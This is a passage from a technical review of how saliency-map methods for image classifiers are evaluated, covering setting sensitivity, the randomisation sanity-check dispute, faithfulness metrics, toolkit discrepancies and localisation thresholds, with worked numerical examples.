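The usual choice is the last convolutional layer, where the maps are small. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) examines a CIFAR-10 network whose maps at this layer are 4 × 4. Those 16 values must be stretched over an image of 1,024 pixels, and the interpolation rule determines how they spread. Rao and colleagues used bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring values, and they attribute some of the importance that ended up in the wrong part of their test images to this step alone.

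The layer at which a method is applied matters even more. Rao and colleagues joined four photographs of different classes into one image and measured how much of the positive attribution for a class fell on the photograph of that class. Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and gradient × input did about equally well when applied to the final convolutional layer. At the input, integrated gradients and gradient × input gave noisy maps, while Grad-CAM marked edges in all four photographs. Papers typically compute Grad-CAM at the last layer and integrated gradients at the input, so comparing the two methods also means comparing an explanation of a small part of the network with an explanation of all of it.

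### Sample counts, patch sizes and random seeds

Bansal and colleagues tested how much common settings change a map. They used 1,735 photographs from ImageNet, a large set of labelled images. They tested two standard classifiers, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, and a robust version of each, trained on adversarial examples. For every image, they made a map with a reference setting, usually the method's default, and compared it with maps made after changing one setting.

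The table gives their average scores on the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch and equals 1 when they are identical. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. The sliding-patch method covers one square at a time and records the change in the class probability. Meaningful Perturbation searches for a small region that removes the prediction when it is blurred.

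| Method and setting changed | GoogLeNet | Robust GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 | Robust ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad, 50 to 800 noisy copies | 0.64 | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| Sliding patch, width changed by 1 pixel | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Sliding patch, widths from 5 to 53 pixels | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| LIME, random seed | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Meaningful Perturbation, random seed | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.95 |

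LIME has the lowest scores for both standard networks, although only the seed changed. The seed determines which combinations of regions LIME hides, so a different seed leads to a different fitted model. Drawing more samples should reduce this variation, but Bansal and colleagues still found noticeable differences between maps made with 500 and 1,000 samples.

Patches of different sizes measure different things, so more sampling does not remove the differences between their maps. Bansal and colleagues placed a tennis ball 84 pixels wide on an empty background. Patches up to 29 pixels wide gave a blank map, since covering a small part of the ball hardly affected the prediction. With a ball only 19 pixels wide, large patches marked an area bigger than the ball. The right patch size depends on the size of the object, which the user may not know in advance.

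Meaningful Perturbation was also sensitive to the blur radius and the number of search steps. A larger radius made the maps noisier for the standard ResNet and smoother for the robust one. The search settled within about 10 steps on the robust ResNet, but on the standard one the map could still change after the default 300 steps. A comparison of the two networks could therefore lead to a different conclusion depending on when the search was stopped.

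Robust networks mostly gave steadier maps, but large changes in patch size made the robust ResNet's maps less consistent than the standard one's. For LIME, the robust networks' advantage in the table did not hold under all the similarity measures. Bansal and colleagues suggest that adversarial training protects against small changes to pixels but not against covering whole regions, as both methods do. Switching to a robust network for steadier maps also means much lower accuracy, 51% and 56% compared with 69% and 76%.

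Smoother maps can also hide real differences between networks. As Bansal and colleagues increased the number of noisy copies in SmoothGrad, the standard ResNet's maps became up to 1.4 times as similar to the robust ResNet's plain gradient maps.

### Signs, channels and outliers

Most methods produce three numbers per pixel, one for each colour, and papers differ in how they combine them into one. If the numbers are 3, −2 and −1, the largest absolute value is 3, the sum is 0 and the sum of absolute values is 6, so the same pixel can look important or irrelevant. Simonyan and colleagues took the largest absolute value. Rao and colleagues summed the absolute values for the plain gradient and guided backpropagation, and the signed values for the other methods.

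Code then rescales the map for display or comparison. Bansal and colleagues divided most of their maps by the largest absolute value in each. One extreme pixel can then push all the others towards zero and leave the map looking almost empty. Clipping the highest values first avoids this but adds another setting, the clipping point. (The threshold that turns a map into a marked region comes later still and belongs to the localisation test.)

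### When the same function gets two maps

The plain gradient depends only on the function a network computes, so two networks that give the same output for every input also have the same gradients, even if they are built differently. This property is called implementation invariance, and some forms of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) lack it.

LRP passes the output score backwards through the network. At each layer, a rule divides a neuron's share of the score among the neurons that feed into it. The z⁺ rule counts only positive contributions. Suppose a neuron receives 2 from one part of the image. Adding two connections from another part, contributing +10 and −10, leaves the total at 2. The z⁺ rule ignores the −10 and divides the neuron's share in the ratio 2 to 10, so five-sixths of it goes to a part of the image that has no effect on the output.

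Rao and colleagues built this situation in a full network. They joined four photographs and gave each its own classifier, which had no connection to the other three photographs. They then added a layer with two extra neurons that collected signals from the disconnected photographs with opposite signs. The outputs did not change, but nearly all the relevance moved to photographs that could not have influenced them.

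A milder version of this problem arises in ordinary code. Many networks contain batch normalisation, which rescales the values passing between layers. Before applying LRP, a programmer can merge this step into a neighbouring layer or rewrite it as a separate one. The network's predictions are the same either way, but the LRP map may differ. The map also depends on the parameters of LRP's rules. The γ rule, for example, gives extra weight to positive contributions, and Rao and colleagues found that maps at the input located objects poorly for γ up to 0.01 but well at 0.25, a common setting. Reporting only that LRP was used therefore leaves out choices that can change the map.

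### Retraining the network

Woerl and colleagues measured how much the gradient map changes when someone has to retrain a network because its weights are missing. They trained 30 copies of ResNet18 on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, each with different random starting weights. The copies were about equally accurate, at 87.4% to 89.1%.

For each image, Woerl and colleagues calculated the average map across networks and the standard deviation at each pixel, then divided the overall size of the average map by that of the standard deviations. This signal-to-noise ratio averaged about 0.59, so the variation between networks was some 70% larger than the pattern they shared. For some images, two networks marked areas that barely overlapped. A slower, more conventional training procedure raised the ratio only to 0.79. In a separate test, giving every copy the same starting weights raised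 it from 0.69 to 0.83. The maps still varied, so the order in which a network sees its training images also contributes.

Maps from integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, LIME and Grad-CAM also varied between copies of the network, though Grad-CAM maps at the last layer varied less. Averaging maps over many copies reduces the noise in proportion to the square root of the number of copies, so raising the signal-to-noise ratio from 0.59 to 3 would take about 26 copies.

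Whether this variation is a fault depends on what the map is for. Each copy is a different function, so correct explanations of two copies may differ. If a hospital wants to know why its own classifier flagged a scan, the average over 30 other networks is irrelevant. Woerl and colleagues instead consider researchers who train a classifier to find out which features of a tissue sample predict a disease. A pattern that vanishes when they retrain the classifier reveals little about the disease.

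### Mistakes and unreported settings

Many of these differences come from legitimate settings. Explaining a network's logit is no more correct than explaining its probability, and a 17-pixel patch is no more correct than a 29-pixel one. If a tester picks another option and gets a different map, the paper's only fault is not stating its setting. The choice of random seed is also legitimate, but the difference between two seeds is sampling error. Reporting the seed lets others repeat the map, but measuring how much of it is due to chance requires several runs with different seeds.

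Other differences are mistakes, and it is possible to catch some of them without knowing the correct map:

- **Wrong scaling.** If someone feeds pixel values from 0 to 255 into a network trained on values from 0 to 1, the map explains predictions that the network would not make in normal use. A drop in accuracy usually gives this away.
- **Wrong reference.** An author who reports a black reference but passes zeros to a network with standardised inputs has used the dataset's average colour.
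- **Wrong total.** The attributions from integrated gradients should add up to S(x) − S(x̄). A large gap points to too few steps or a faulty formula, such as one with the extra α.
- **Attribution where there is no influence.** In the network with four separate classifiers, any importance assigned to a disconnected photograph is wrong.

The last check can also expose a flaw in a method even when its code is correct. When two of the four photographs showed the same class, Grad-CAM marked both, although only one was connected to the output. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over the whole layer, which discards information about where the gradient came from.

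### The dispute over the randomisation test

Adebayo and colleagues proposed a test for a more basic fault, a map that hardly depends on what the network has learned. The test replaces the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down until all are random, and compares the new map with the original after each step. If the map reflects the learned weights, the similarity should fall.

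"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tested whether maps change when a network's weights are randomized, using the ImageNet classifier Inception v3 and smaller networks. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which combines the two methods, failed because their maps stayed nearly the same even when the network was fully random.

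For integrated gradients and gradient × input, the result depended on whether the attributions kept their signs. Adebayo and colleagues compared maps using rank correlation, which measures how similarly two maps rank the pixels. The correlation stayed high when they used absolute values, but with signed values it fell to zero almost as soon as they had randomised the top layers. For example, suppose four pixels have attributions of 0.9, −0.6, 0.1 and 0 before randomisation, and −0.8, 0.7, 0.1 and 0 after it. The correlation is 1 for the absolute values, because their order is unchanged, and −0.8 for the signed values.

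Adebayo and colleagues attribute the high absolute correlation to multiplying the gradient by the image. A random gradient multiplied by a white digit on a black background still shows the digit, because the black pixels stay at zero. They warn that a person looking at the map from a network with randomized weights could still recognise the bird in the photograph and accept the map as an explanation.

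Mukund Sundararajan and Ankur Taly, two of the inventors of integrated gradients, objected in a 2018 note. According to *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022), they showed that the method passes when the test uses signed values. The sign shows whether an attribution counts for or against the class, so taking absolute values discards information the method is meant to provide. Adebayo and colleagues report the same fall in the signed correlation, so the two sides agree on the measurements. They disagree about whether the explanation is the picture people look at or the signed numbers behind it. A sensible rule would be to test maps in the form the paper presents.

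Binder and colleagues criticise the test on broader grounds. One objection concerns SSIM, which Adebayo and colleagues also used. For two maps A and B, part of its formula is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the maps within a patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. Two maps of pure noise have a covariance near zero, so their similarity is close to zero as well. A method that outputs random numbers would therefore get an almost perfect result. Plain gradients are noisy, which could explain part of their success.

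Binder and colleagues also object that randomising the top layers leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers do not respond to a pixel, no weights above them can make it matter, so a faithful map should keep marking it as irrelevant. Strongly active neurons also tend to keep dominating the output. By a formula they derive, if one group of neurons is at least ten times as active as another of the same size, random weights let the weaker group outweigh it at most about 3% of the time. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer in such a network, its class scores remained strongly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful map should have changed little.

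They conclude that the test can show whether randomisation affects a map at all, but that it should not be used to rank the methods that pass. This seems right, and it does not undermine the main idea of Adebayo and colleagues. It is also a weaker defence of guided backpropagation than it might seem, because the argument about intact lower layers applies to partial randomisation, and guided backpropagation gave almost the same map even after every layer had new weights.

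Yona and Greenfeld (2021) offer a better defence in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, where they argue that the result depends on the images. In an ordinary photograph, the object the network uses often also has the clearest edges, so a trained and a random network may produce similar maps for different reasons. They built images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation then highlighted the relevant object for the trained network and gave a visibly different map for the random one, so it passed the sanity check. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues also found that results depended on how they randomised the network.

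The choice of similarity measure can reverse a result within one study. Adebayo and colleagues count Grad-CAM as passing the test, but on Inception v3 its SSIM scores were among the highest, close to those of guided backpropagation, which failed. Grad-CAM maps are smooth and coarse, so SSIM may overstate their similarity, just as it understates the similarity of noisy maps. Researchers still run the test in its older form. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) uses absolute values with both rank correlation and Pearson correlation, and reports greater similarity under Pearson correlation.

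## Why do papers disagree about which saliency method is most faithful?

Two research groups can start from the same network, images and saliency maps and still disagree about which method is most faithful. Each group has to choose a faithfulness metric, an order in which to remove pixels, a value to replace them with, a stopping point and a set of test images. Any of these choices can change which method ranks first.

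### How the metrics work

Like deletion AUC, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) tracks the output while the test removes pixels in an order set by the map. Tomsett and colleagues give this formula:

AOPC = ⟨ 1/(L + 1) · Σₖ [ f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾) ] ⟩, with k running from 1 to L

- x⁽⁰⁾ is the original image, and x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k removals.
- f is the probability of the class that the network predicts.
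- L is the number of removals before the test stops.
- The angle brackets mean an average over all images.

For a single image, AOPC equals the starting probability minus the average height of the curve used to compute deletion AUC. If both tests remove the same pixels, a large AOPC therefore means a small deletion AUC.

Researchers calculate AOPC for two removal orders. If they remove the most relevant pixels first, which is also the order used for deletion AUC, a high AOPC is good. If they remove the least relevant pixels first, the output should fall slowly, so a low AOPC is good.

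Other metrics check whether a pixel's score matches the effect of removing it. The simplest replaces one pixel at a time:

F = ρ(R, Δ), with Δᵢ = f(x) − f(xᵢ)

Here Rᵢ is the map's score for pixel i, xᵢ is the image with only that pixel replaced, and ρ is the Pearson correlation. One pixel of a large photograph hardly affects the output, so Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, use a version called faithfulness correlation, which replaces random sets of pixels. In symbols:

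FC = ρ( R̄_S , f(x) − f(x_S) ), taken over many random sets S

R̄_S is the average score of the pixels in S, and x_S is the image with those pixels replaced.

Infidelity compares the change in output that a map predicts with the change that occurs. Le, Nauta and colleagues, in *Benchmarking eXplainable AI*, define it as

INFD = E[ ( δ · Φ − ( f(x) − f(x − δ) ) )² ]

where δ is a random change subtracted from the image, Φ is the map, and E is the average over many such changes. A perfect map scores zero. The user decides how large the changes are and what form they take.

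These metrics depend on different properties of a map. AOPC depends only on how the map ranks the pixels. The correlations also depend on the spacing between the pixels' scores, and infidelity depends on the scale of the scores as well. Doubling every score in a map leaves its AOPC and correlations unchanged but usually changes its infidelity, even though the two maps look the same after rescaling for display.

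### A fill value that reverses a ranking

For example, a model that computes x₁ + 2·x₂ outputs 1.9 for the input (0.9, 0.5). Map A ranks x₁ as more important, and map B ranks x₂ higher. The table shows how the output changes under two fill values when the inputs are removed in each map's order, most relevant first.

| | Fill value 0 | Fill value 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in output after removing only x₁ | 0.9 | 0.5 |
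| Fall in output after removing only x₂ | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| AOPC of map A | 0.93 | 0.40 |
| AOPC of map B | 0.97 | 0.30 |

Map B is better with a fill value of 0, and map A is better with 0.4. The correlation F changes more abruptly because, with two inputs, it can only be 1 or −1. With a fill value of 0, map B scores 1 and map A scores −1, and with 0.4 they swap scores.

With a fill value v, removing x₁ lowers the output by 0.9 − v, and removing x₂ lowers it by 1 − 2v. These are equal at v = 0.1, so a small change in the fill value near that point can reverse the ranking. Both 0 and 0.4 are acceptable fill values. The input x₂ has twice the weight of x₁, but replacing its value of 0.5 with 0.4 changes the output only a little. If a paper reports that it used AOPC but not the fill value, a reader cannot tell which of the two maps would rank higher.

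For this model, integrated gradients gives (0.9, 1.0) with a reference of 0 and (0.5, 0.2) with a reference of 0.4. These values equal the falls in the table. A method can therefore gain an advantage just because its reference matches the metric's fill value.

### Two fill values and two removal orders on CIFAR-10

Tomsett and colleagues tested how much these choices matter for a real network. They trained a small CIFAR-10 classifier to 86% accuracy and scored maps for all 10,000 test images. The maps came from the plain gradient, gradient × input, deep Taylor decomposition (a relative of LRP that gives no negative scores) and SHAP, which uses an idea from game theory to divide the output among the pixels. An edge detector, which ignores the network, served as a baseline. They filled removed pixels with either the dataset's average colour or random colours, and in the AOPC tests they removed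 up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels in each image.

When the most relevant pixels were replaced first, gradient × input ranked highest with the average colour as the replacement, and SHAP ranked highest with random colours. The plain gradient tied with deep Taylor decomposition when the replacement was the average colour, but ranked above it with random colours. The ranking by single-pixel correlation also changed, but this is weaker evidence because every method's average correlation was close to zero.

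Reversing the removal order made a bigger difference. When the least relevant pixels were removed first, the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition scored best and gradient × input scored worst. This ranking was the same for both fill values.

Tomsett and colleagues think edges explain part of the reversal. Edge-like maps assign low relevance to large areas of flat colour, and replacing those areas with the average colour removes little that the classifier needs. The same maps do badly when the most relevant pixels are replaced first, because painting over an edge in one colour changes its contrast without erasing it. Edge-like maps scored better when Tomsett and colleagues used random colours, which break up edges more effectively.

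Negative scores probably contributed too. Gradient × input and SHAP give negative scores to pixels that count against the class, and the test removed the most negative ones first. Removing such pixels should raise the class probability, but for 59% of the images that probability was already above 0.99 and could barely rise. Both methods did worse than a random removal order over the whole test set, but better than random on the 1,600 images for which the network's confidence was 0.8 or less. A group that ranked pixels by absolute value would have removed different ones first and might have reached a different conclusion.

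Scores also varied with the class of the image. Saliency maps for frog images generally scored better than those for other classes when the most relevant pixels were removed first, and worse when the least relevant were removed first. The same method could therefore get different scores on two samples of CIFAR-10 with different proportions of frogs.

### How much the ranking varies between images

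An average over 10,000 images can be precise even if the ranking changes a lot from one image to the next. Tomsett and colleagues measured this variation with Krippendorff's α, a statistic for agreement between raters. They treated each image as a rater that ranks the methods:

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means every image gives the same ranking, and 0 means the rankings are no more alike than random ones. Researchers often consider values below 0.65 unreliable.

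| Metric | Average colour, with edge detector | Random colours, with edge detector | Average colour, without it | Random colours, without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOPC, most relevant first, 20 pixels | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| AOPC, most relevant first, 100 pixels | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| AOPC, least relevant first, 100 pixels | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Single-pixel correlation | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

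The highest agreement under any setting was 0.48, partly because the edge detector ranked low fairly consistently. Among the four real saliency methods, the highest agreement was 0.37.

The overall averages can still be right when agreement is low, and their confidence intervals were very narrow. Low agreement matters more to someone who needs to know which method to trust for a single image, or who averages over only a few dozen. Different methods may also really be more faithful for different images, in which case a low α would reflect how the methods behave rather than a fault in the metric.

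Tomsett and colleagues also compared the metrics image by image. For SHAP, scores from the two removal orders had a rank correlation of 0.77. Because a high score is good in one test and bad in the other, this means SHAP tended to do well by one test on the same images where it did badly by the other. This is probably because the network's confidence drops easily on some images, whichever pixels are removed first. When the most relevant pixels were removed first and only the fill value changed, correlations ranged from 0.57 to 0.77, depending on the method.

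These results all come from one network and one dataset. Tomsett and colleagues present them as an example of how faithfulness metrics can fail, and do not claim to know how often the metrics are unreliable.

### The same metric in four programs

Many researchers now calculate these metrics with shared software. Le and colleagues found 17 toolkits with at least one metric for evaluating explanations, and counted 86 metrics in them. They recommend that most developers of explanation methods use Quantus, a well-documented library that covers the widest range of explanation types. The same metric can have different names in different toolkits. For example, "Avg-Sensitivity" in Quantus is called "Sensitivity" in Captum, a library of explanation methods for PyTorch.

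Toolkits can also calculate different quantities under the same name. Le and colleagues tested this directly with infidelity, because more toolkits included it than any other metric. They made three maps for a single MNIST digit, one each with the plain gradient, integrated gradients, and GradientShap, a variant of integrated gradients that averages over a sample of references. They then scored each map with the metric's original code and with three toolkits, all on default settings.

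| Program | Integrated gradients | GradientShap | Plain gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | 1.21 | 1.56 | 10.02 |
| Quantus | 24,780 | 25,635 | 5,356,752 |
| Captum | 5,735 | 7,098 | 7,423 |
| InterpretDL | 2.36 | 3.19 | 13.81 |

For the same integrated gradients map of the same digit, Quantus computes an infidelity about 20,000 times as high as the original code does. Le and colleagues attribute the differences to the programs' default perturbations.

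The two-input model shows how a perturbation can have such a large effect. With a reference of 0, integrated gradients gives x₂ a score of 1.0, although its weight is 2. If δ changes x₂ by 0.1, the output change predicted from the map is 0.1, the real change is 0.2, and the squared error is 0.01. If δ changes x₂ by 1, ten times as much, the squared error is 1, so the infidelity is a hundred times as high.

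Perturbation size probably doesn't explain the whole difference. For a linear model, changing it would multiply every method's score by the same factor. In the table, however, switching from the original code to Quantus multiplies integrated gradients' score by about 20,000 and the plain gradient's by more than 500,000. Similarly, the plain gradient's infidelity is only 5% higher than GradientShap's in Captum but about 200 times as high in Quantus.

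However, the ranking was the same in all four programs, with integrated gradients first, GradientShap second and the plain gradient last. This is encouraging but limited evidence, since it rests on three maps of one image. The scores of the first two methods also differ by only about 3% in Quantus. Because infidelity is averaged over random perturbations, a second run might reverse a gap that small, and Le and colleagues do not estimate how much the scores vary between runs.

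### Bugs in public code and matched references

Some disagreements come from faulty code. *Path Choice Matters for Clear Attribution in Path Methods* (2024) introduced SAMP, which, like integrated gradients, adds up gradients along a path between a reference and the image, but searches for a path that concentrates the attribution on a few pixels. Before comparing SAMP with other methods on deletion and insertion, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues noticed that published results differed widely. They reimplemented all the methods and fixed "some bugs in the public code".

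The paper does not name the code or describe the bugs, so other researchers cannot tell from it which earlier results are affected or whether the corrections changed any ranking.

Zhang and colleagues also changed the protocol. They tracked the class's logit instead of its probability and divided it by the logit for the complete image. Logits can be negative, so the scores can fall outside the range 0 to 1, and an improved version of SAMP reached a deletion score of −0.137 on MNIST. In their test on ImageNet photographs, RISE scored 0.282, whereas Petsiuk and colleagues had reported 0.0980. Both papers call the metric deletion, but the two scores are not comparable because the 0.282 comes from logits of a ResNet-50 and the 0.0980 from probabilities of a VGG16.

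Their experiments also contain a real case of the advantage in the two-input example. SAMP builds its map from two paths, one that removes pixels from the image and one that inserts them into a reference. Zhang and colleagues varied the reference for the inserting path and kept the metric the same. The insertion score, for which higher is better, was 1.130 with the reference they recommend, 0.779 with black and 0.681 with uniform random values. They explain that the recommended reference matches the one in the metric, which starts from a blurred image. (Their main text describes it as Gaussian noise and the appendix as a Gaussian blur, so even this setting is ambiguous.)

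The effect is large enough to change SAMP's rank. The eleven rival methods had insertion scores from 0.575 to 0.898. SAMP beats all of them with the matching reference, but its score with uniform random values would put it behind nine of them. Similarly, SAMP got its best deletion score using only the removing path and its best insertion score using only the inserting path. Part of its lead probably comes from how closely the method resembles the test.

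### Larger comparisons

Klein and colleagues built the LATEC benchmark so that results would depend less on any single metric. It covers 17 saliency methods and 20 metrics, 11 of them for faithfulness, and applies them to photographs and scans, three-dimensional volumes, and point clouds (objects stored as sets of points in space). It uses three datasets and three networks for each kind of data.

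They also reviewed 18 earlier studies and found contradictory results for some methods, including Grad-CAM. Most of the studies had tested only a few methods, and none had included Expected Gradients, which was among the best for faithfulness and robustness in LATEC. Some papers may disagree about which method is best because they tested different ones.

The metrics in LATEC often disagreed. Klein and colleagues tested whether metrics for the same property ranked a method more consistently than random rankings would. On images, they usually did for Expected Gradients, but for gradient × input, DeepLIFT, ScoreCAM and occlusion (the sliding-patch method), they did in only about 27% of cases.

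Occlusion's ranks suggest that the fill value is not the only cause of the disagreement. Occlusion ranked second of 17 methods by faithfulness correlation but 16th by pixel flipping, even though both metrics replaced 224 features at a time with black. The main difference is that faithfulness correlation measures a correlation over random sets of features, while pixel flipping replaces pixels in the order of their scores and tracks the output as the replacements accumulate.

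Occlusion ranked third under region perturbation, which resembles pixel flipping but removes square patches. The shape of the removed area may explain this, since occlusion also works by covering patches. But region perturbation also filled the removed area with random values instead of black. Each metric in LATEC's image tests has one fill value, so readers cannot separate the two effects using the main rankings.

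Klein and colleagues chose the other metric settings separately for each dataset. For example, the blur for the insertion test had a width parameter of 5 on ImageNet, 40 on aerial photographs and 120 on retinal scans. They adjusted a metric's settings if its scores were almost uniform or hardly differed between methods. They made these adjustments before ranking any methods, which is a reasonable safeguard against favouring one, but the procedure still selects for settings that make methods look different.

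Small samples also limit LATEC's results. It scores each method on 50 examples per dataset and network. Tomsett and colleagues found low agreement between images, which suggests that 50 could be too few to separate similar methods. LATEC partly compensates by combining medians across datasets and networks. LIME ranked near the bottom for most faithfulness metrics on images, but Klein and colleagues made each of its maps from only ten samples, so they tested a very rough version of the method.

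Within a given kind of data, rankings in LATEC were mostly consistent across datasets and networks. The exceptions were Grad-CAM and its relatives, whose ranks varied between networks, and LRP, which behaved differently on transformers. Transformers split an image into patches and use attention to pass information between them.

In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, an August 2026 preprint, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues tested 13 methods on eight networks and concluded that rankings from convolutional networks, the older type of image classifier, do not reliably carry over to transformers. They used the same data, preprocessing, target classes and Quantus settings throughout, so that differences would reflect the networks and not the metric's configuration.

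The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. LATEC included one transformer for each kind of data, while Nishankar and colleagues added newer designs, including some that restrict attention to small windows or replace it with a calculation that takes less compute. Seven of their eight networks are transformer variants, leaving one convolutional network for comparison. Their main examples mostly concern localisation and robustness rather than faithfulness. They report that faithfulness correlation did little to distinguish the methods. When scores are nearly equal, ranks can change without a meaningful difference in faithfulness.

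Keeping the Quantus settings fixed is a sensible way to isolate the effect of the network, but the rankings might change with a different fill value. The same fill could also disturb one network more than another. Outsiders may not be able to check either possibility yet. The abstract describes the code as available, but according to a footnote, the code, configuration files and raw results will be released only once a journal accepts the paper.

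### When a ranking within one toolkit is informative

Le and colleagues advise against comparing values from different toolkits but consider comparisons within one toolkit "still valuable". This is a reasonable response to the discrepancies in their table, because if a default setting multiplies every method's score by 1,000, the methods' ranking stays the same, and the ranking is usually what matters in a paper.

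Their own data support the reply best for large differences. The plain gradient produced a visibly noisy map and came last in every program. The evidence for ranking integrated gradients above GradientShap is much weaker. LATEC provides a partial check, since GradientShap is another name for Expected Gradients. By infidelity on images, integrated gradients ranked 8th of 17, the plain gradient 10th and Expected Gradients 11th. Integrated gradients is still ahead, but the plain gradient now ranks above Expected Gradients. That difference is only one rank, and Klein and colleagues had rescaled the maps and dropped negative scores, which can change infidelity.

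Papers that use the same toolkit can still use different fill values, because users can usually change them. Tomsett and colleagues used the same metric on the same maps, and changing the fill alone changed which method scored best. A ranking from one toolkit is good evidence that one method scored better on average for that network under those settings. To support the broader claim that the method is more faithful, the ranking should also hold with another reasonable fill value and with the opposite removal order. Gradient × input would have failed both checks on CIFAR-10. The edge detector would have passed if only the fill value were checked, since it was among the best with both fills when the least relevant pixels were removed first.

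## How much do thresholds change localisation results?

Localisation tests compare a saliency map with a person's outline of an object. They need a threshold to convert the map's continuous pixel scores into the outline's two categories, object and background. Unlike the faithfulness metrics, they remove no pixels, so they need no fill value.

The evaluator first rescales the map, usually so that its highest score is 1. Every pixel that scores at least τ, the binarisation threshold, then counts as marked. Many tests also draw the tightest box around the marked pixels. The result is a region M, which the evaluator compares with the annotated region G:

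IoU = |M ∩ G| / |M ∪ G|

Papers report either the average intersection over union (IoU) or the share of images whose IoU reaches a cut-off, δ. Most use the conventional δ of 0.5. They omit τ more often than δ, as Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) found when they checked six localisation methods in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*. One paper did not discuss τ, and another mentioned only a grid search. Choe and colleagues list the τ used in the code as unknown for two methods.

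### Two maps and two thresholds

Suppose that an image is a row of ten pixels, with the object on pixels 3 to 7.

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Map B | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

At τ = 0.2, map A marks exactly the five object pixels, for an IoU of 1.00, while map B marks nine pixels and gets 5/9, or 0.56. Raising τ to 0.5 reverses the ranking, because map A then marks only pixels 4 to 6 and falls to 0.60, while map B marks exactly the object pixels and gets 1.00.

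The cut-off δ can hide this reversal. All four IoUs are above 0.5, so with δ = 0.5 both maps pass at either value of τ. With δ = 0.7, only map A passes at τ = 0.2 and only map B passes at τ = 0.5.

Rescaling also affects localisation results. Some code divides by the highest score, and some also subtracts the lowest score first. Subtraction lowers the scores of pixels 1 and 9 in map B from 0.3 to 0.22, so at τ = 0.25 they drop out of the marked region and the IoU rises from 0.56 to 0.71. Choe and colleagues found that the paper and code for CutMix, one of the six methods, both use a threshold of 0.15 but rescale the scores differently.

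### Integrating over thresholds

An evaluator can avoid choosing τ by calculating the IoU at every threshold and taking the area under the curve:

AUC-IoU = ∫₀¹ IoU(τ) dτ

For map A, the IoU is 0.5 for τ from 0 to 0.05, 1 from 0.05 to 0.3, 0.6 from 0.3 to 0.6, and 0.2 from 0.6 to 1. The area under the IoU curve is 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.535. The same calculation gives 0.673 for map B.

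Map B now ranks higher, although each map outlines the object perfectly at some threshold. The area does not show this best-case result, which is what matters to someone who can tune τ before using the map. The area also depends on how the scores are spread. Taking the square root of every score in map A keeps the pixels in the same order, so the map can still mark exactly the same regions, but the area rises to 0.617.

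Choe and colleagues use two other measures. For boxes, they report the share of images that pass at the best τ. For pixel-level outlines, they report the area under the curve of precision (the share of marked pixels that lie on the object) against recall (the share of the object's pixels that are marked). Maps A and B get perfect scores on both measures because every object pixel in each map has a higher value than every background pixel.

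These measures still apply each threshold to the whole test set. If one method had produced map A for one image and map B for another, no single threshold would outline both objects exactly.

### Progress that came from tuning

Choe and colleagues developed these measures for weakly supervised object localisation, in which researchers train a classifier using only image labels such as "duck", then use a map from the classifier to find the object. The standard baseline is class activation mapping (CAM), a 2016 forerunner of Grad-CAM. CAM tends to mark only the most distinctive part of an object, such as a bird's head. Later methods tried to spread the map over the whole object, often by hiding parts of the image or of the network's internal features during training.

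In published results, the share of images given both the right class and a good enough bounding box rose from 49.4% to 62.3% on CUB, a set of bird photographs, and from 43.6% to 48.7% on ImageNet.

The task is meant to exclude location labels, but researchers had used them indirectly to choose settings. One team chose τ after "observing a few qualitative results", and others compared settings on the test set. A fixed τ can also favour a method that only broadens the map. In an example from Choe and colleagues, two later methods spread the scores over more of a duck's body than CAM did, but the best box each map could give was hardly better than CAM's.

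They retested CAM and five later methods on three networks and three datasets. Every method had the same number of annotated images for tuning, separate from the test set, and the same training length. They tried 30 random combinations of settings for each method and scored the best one without fixing τ. The later journal version, *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020), repeated the comparison with fully trained networks instead of the best checkpoints from training. It also averaged the box scores over three values of δ and scored the bird images with pixel-level outlines.

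| Average score relative to CAM (points) | Conference version | Journal version |
|---|---|---|
| HaS | +0.2 | −1.4 |
| ACoL | −0.9 | −3.7 |
| SPG | −1.1 | −0.9 |
| ADL | −0.1 | −1.8 |
| CutMix | +0.1 | −0.5 |
| Model trained directly on the tuning images | +11.9 | +7.8 |
| Blob in the centre of every image | −11.5 | −14.0 |

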